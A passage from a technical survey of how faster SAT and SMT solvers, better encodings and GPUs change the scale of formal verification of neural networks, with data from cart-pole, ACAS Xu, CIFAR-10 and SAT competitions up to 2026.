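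For the cart-pole with plain constraints, the running time grew by a factor of 46 from one step to two and by a factor of 7 from two to three. A solver 100 times faster could cover 1.2 more steps in the same time at the higher factor and 2.4 more at the lower one. If the factor had stayed at 7, four steps would have taken 76 minutes, five steps almost nine hours and six steps about 61 hours. With the hundredfold speedup, five steps would have taken about five minutes and six steps 37 minutes, so within the experiment's 15-minute limit iSAT3 would have covered five steps instead of three, or 100 milliseconds of motion instead of 60.

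The special functions changed how solving time grew with the number of steps. With them, one step took 0.34 seconds and 100 steps took 5.94 seconds. Between 10 and 100 steps, the time grew almost linearly, by about 0.06 seconds per step. On the one-step instance, the smallest, the functions gave only a sixfold speedup, less than the 2013 paper reported for iSAT's improvements, so a developer who tested only that instance would have missed most of their benefit.

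The table compares several kinds of growth:

| Running time | Tenfold speedup | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 46 per step | 0.6 more steps | 1.2 more | 1.8 more |
| × 7 per step | 1.2 more steps | 2.4 more | 3.5 more |
| × 2 per step | 3.3 more steps | 6.6 more | 10 more |
| proportional to k² | 3.2 times as many steps | 10 times | 32 times |
| proportional to k | 10 times as many steps | 100 times | 1,000 times |

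### Where the argument is weaker

The argument assumes that running time grows exponentially, but the cart-pole data can't establish this. They contain only two growth factors for the simple property, first 46 and then 7.

The 2023 experiments on electric-motor networks allow a similar test for network size. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 16, 32 and 64 neurons, MathSAT took 4.6, 183 and 2,891 seconds. The time grew by 26 percent per added neuron between 16 and 32 neurons, and by 9 percent between 32 and 64. If growth continued at 9 percent, a hundredfold speedup would allow 53 more neurons in the same time, or 117 in total. But the last two times also fit a power law, in which doubling the layer multiplies the time by about 16. The same speedup would then allow a layer of about 200 neurons. Three running times are too few to tell which forecast is better.

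Larger networks are not always harder to verify, either. In 2026 Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested α,β-CROWN on six convolutional image classifiers trained to be easy to prove robust. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. Ladner and colleagues include the results in their competition report. For colour changes of up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, widening one network raised the number of timeouts from 658 to 1,433. For networks trained and tested with changes of up to 8, the wider version had 132 timeouts and the narrower one 134.

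A constant-factor speedup also matters more when someone has thousands of queries and doesn't need to solve larger ones. Kaulen's test consisted of 60,000 queries, of which 2,994 timed out. Those timeouts alone would take 35 days to run one after another, and a verifier ten times faster could do the same work in three and a half. Even a single query can benefit, since a hundredfold speedup would have cut HySAT's 27-hour run on the robot-arm network to 16 minutes.

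Kaulen's figures also set a limit on what speed can achieve. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness. If every timeout turned into a proof, certified accuracy would rise by the share of timeouts and no further:

| Images and largest colour change | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit with unlimited time |
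|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

A faster verifier could be very useful for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. This network classifies more images correctly than the standard one (85.4 percent against 83.5) and may also be more robust, but α,β-CROWN is too slow to determine whether it is. At 8/255, even an infinitely fast verifier would add little more than one percentage point, so progress has to come from better networks.

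### Old SAT solvers on the same machine

In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran competition-winning SAT solvers from three decades on the same computers, an experiment that network verification lacks. They wanted to refute the claim, which they attribute to two pioneers of clause learning, that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough for almost twenty years.

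Getting the old programs to work took nearly 10,000 lines of patches. Some of them silently cut off clauses above a fixed length, which can change the answer. Each run had up to 5,000 seconds. (The slides give the limit as 500, but the best solver's successful runs took 936 seconds on average.)

Of 400 formulas from the 2022 competition, GRASP (1997) solved 7, Chaff (2001) solved 47, the 2008 version of MiniSat solved 190, and a 2021 version of Kissat solved 284. Progress continued after 2008, but more slowly than before.

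How large the progress appears depends heavily on the formulas. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, extended the comparison to the 2023 competition:

| Solver | 2002 formulas (100) | 2011 formulas (300) | 2022 formulas (400) | 2023 formulas (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatELite, 2005 | 64 | 156 | 148 | 110 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 67 | 193 | 190 | 141 |
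| Lingeling, 2013 | 77 | 201 | 202 | 158 |
| Kissat, 2022 | 80 | 249 | 281 | 232 |

The best solvers seem to have barely improved on the oldest formulas from 2013 to 2022, solving 3 more out of 100. On the 2022 formulas, they solved 79 more out of 400. Progress is harder to see on the old formulas because the older solver could already solve most of the ones that the newer solver can.

Results on new formulas may exaggerate how much solvers have improved. The winner of the 2023 competition, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 53 more of that year's formulas than Kissat, for a total of 285, but nine fewer of the previous year's. Biere and colleagues suspect that the rule requiring teams to submit their own benchmarks favoured techniques that several teams were relying on that year.

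Every solver ran on the same hardware, so these gains come from software alone. The Time Leap Challenge (Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider, 2020) compared the effects of software and hardware by running twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers. It found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better machines.

It is less clear how much this progress speeds up network verification. Results from bounded model checking suggest the gain may be small. Pollitt and colleagues found that CaDiCaL 3.0 solved 326 of 400 ordinary competition formulas, compared with 307 for version 2.0. They then used both versions to unroll hardware circuits, none of which was a neural network, for 5,000 seconds each. The new version completed 141,931 unrolling depths in total, only 0.3 percent more than the old version's 141,507. This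 would happen if solving time grew exponentially with depth, although the total may also hide large gains on a few circuits.

### Encodings, bounds and graphics processors

One experiment described earlier measured the effects of the SAT solver and the encoding separately on a neural network. For the digit classifier with 6-bit arithmetic, switching solvers cut the median time by a factor of about three, and the new encoding then cut it by a factor of several hundred, although the medians cover different sets of solved queries.

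The special functions for the cart-pole and the repair to iSAT's long sums had similar effects. In 2016, Scheibler, Erb and Becker tailored a solver to chip testing that ran up to 50 times faster than a similar general method, according to the abstract at the University of Freiburg. They concluded that a good encoding and the fastest standard solver do not guarantee the best performance.

In 2011 Kupferschmid and three colleagues doubled the performance of their bounded model checker for circuits by simplifying formulas between steps. Where running time grows by a factor of 7 per step, a constant doubling in speed lets a solver get only about a third of a step further in the same time. But they also reported that the method seemed to help more on larger and deeper problems, which would make it more valuable than a constant doubling.

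Better bounds can have this effect in network verifiers. In the worst case, bounds that settle ten more ReLU neurons save as much work as a 1,024-fold speedup. The clearest evidence is the 2017 test that kept Gurobi as the solver and changed only the constraints. Planet's triangle constraints made Gurobi practical.

Graphics processors, by contrast, check cases faster but don't reduce the number that need checking. In the 2021 experiments, β-CROWN handled each case about 5,000 times faster than linear programming, but it examined so many more cases that the average time fell only tenfold. If each further level of splitting doubled the number of cases, a 5,000-fold speedup per case would allow about 12 more levels in the same time.

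Training a network differently can also shorten verification. For the obstacle-avoiding robot, CORA was about 180 times faster on the network trained on whole sets of states. This isn't a speedup as defined above, because the two runs used different networks, and the approach helps only those who are free to retrain.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks are the closest thing the field has to a fixed benchmark. The 2026 competition used 45 networks and ten properties, as the Stanford team did with Reluplex in 2017. Checking four properties on every network and the other six on one network each gives the competition's 186 instances.

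α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186 in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Dividing Reluplex's times by this limit gives a lower bound for the speedup:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Speedup by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: score below a limit | 2.7 hours per proof | at least 80 |
| Intruder straight ahead, first version | 11 minutes per proof | at least 5 |
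| Intruder straight ahead, second version | 5 minutes per proof | at least 2 |
| Five properties, each on one network | 5 to 50 hours | at least 150 to 1,500 |

The lower bounds are small for the easy properties only because the time limit is the same for all properties. Actual times can be much shorter than the limit. For example, α,β-CROWN and nnenum each needed less than three seconds on one instance. The 2026 tools also solved the four instances of the distant-intruder property on which Reluplex had timed out, but no speedup can be calculated for those.

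Part of these speedups comes from nine years of progress in hardware. The three leading tools each ran on a server with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card, which Reluplex could not have used. But nnenum is fast on these networks without a graphics card. It ran on a server with 64 virtual processors, and how fast Reluplex would run on that server is unknown.

Three tools now solve every ACAS Xu instance, so the number of solved instances can hardly show further progress on that benchmark. In 2026 the competition's organisers made it easier to repeat the SAT researchers' experiment by publishing their evaluation platform, which lets a laboratory run submitted tools on its own server. With some repairs to old code, someone could run verifiers from several years on the same machine and the same instances.

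### Solvers that AI systems helped to improve

The SAT solver that won the 2025 competition, AE-Kissat-MAB, came from a method in which a large language model helps to evolve a solver's code. Hang Ding and six colleagues developed the method. Pollitt and colleagues ran the result against the 2024 winner, an ordinary version of Kissat, on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition:

| Solver | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable, with a checked proof |
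|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB, 2025 | 176 | 164 | 138 |
| Kissat, 2024 | 166 | 168 | 146 |
| CaDiCaL 3.0 | 156 | 170 | 166 |

The AI-assisted version solved six more formulas than Kissat overall. It did better on satisfiable formulas and slightly worse on unsatisfiable ones, so in verification it would be a good choice for finding counterexamples and a poorer one for proofs. The differences are small enough that another set of formulas might reverse them.

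Vibecheck, the AI-written verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, is the stronger example for neural networks. Most of its methods were already known, so the clear speedup from AI was in the programming. This matters for the HySAT family too, because the special functions for the cart-pole and the dedicated sigmoid propagator were both written by hand, and Grundt and colleagues doubted that such work was always worth the effort. If AI can write and test a propagator with little effort, that doubt carries less weight, although a mistake in the propagator could still produce a false proof.

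### The largest networks so far

The table lists the largest networks in the experiments described so far, for each solver and kind of task:

| Year | Solver | Network | What it proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | HySAT, with boxes | 3 hidden sigmoid neurons | output range over the whole input domain |
| 2015 | iSAT3, with special functions | sigmoid controller, 26 nodes | simple reachability property over 500 steps |
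| 2017 | Reluplex | 300 ReLU neurons | collision-avoidance rules over large input regions |
| 2017 | Planet | digit classifier, 1,341 nodes | one image cannot turn into one particular wrong digit |
| 2021 | Boolector, new encoding | 96 hidden neurons, 6-bit arithmetic | local robustness |
| 2022 | iSAT | 200 hidden sigmoid neurons | a train brakes whenever it is too close |
| 2022 | iSAT | digit classifier, 1,176 hidden sigmoid neurons | single wrong digits ruled out for single images |
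| 2023 | MathSAT | 64 ReLU or 32 sigmoid neurons | weak local property |
| 2026 | CORA | 192 hidden sigmoid neurons | a drone reaches and holds its height over 50 control steps |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | image classifier, 138 million parameters | local robustness, in some cases with every pixel changing |

The rows do not show a single trend, because the properties differ as much as the networks. The fairest comparison within the HySAT family is between the 2010 robot arm and the 2022 braking networks, since both proofs cover large regions of the input space. The number of sigmoid neurons rose from 3 to 200. But the number of inputs fell from six to three, and the solver, the encoding and the computers all changed, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from faster solving.

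Verification tools now routinely verify rules for ReLU networks with a few hundred neurons and about five inputs. They also routinely check the local robustness of many image classifiers, especially those trained with verification in mind. Specialised tools can follow controllers with a few hundred neurons through dozens of steps if the starting states lie close together.

Many systems cannot yet be verified over long runs from a wide range of starting states. In the 2026 cart-pole benchmark, for example, CORA succeeded only with a much smaller set of starting states. Even small vision transformers are still difficult to verify. For large sigmoid networks, iSAT has ruled out individual wrong answers around individual images, but it has not proved a property over all possible images.
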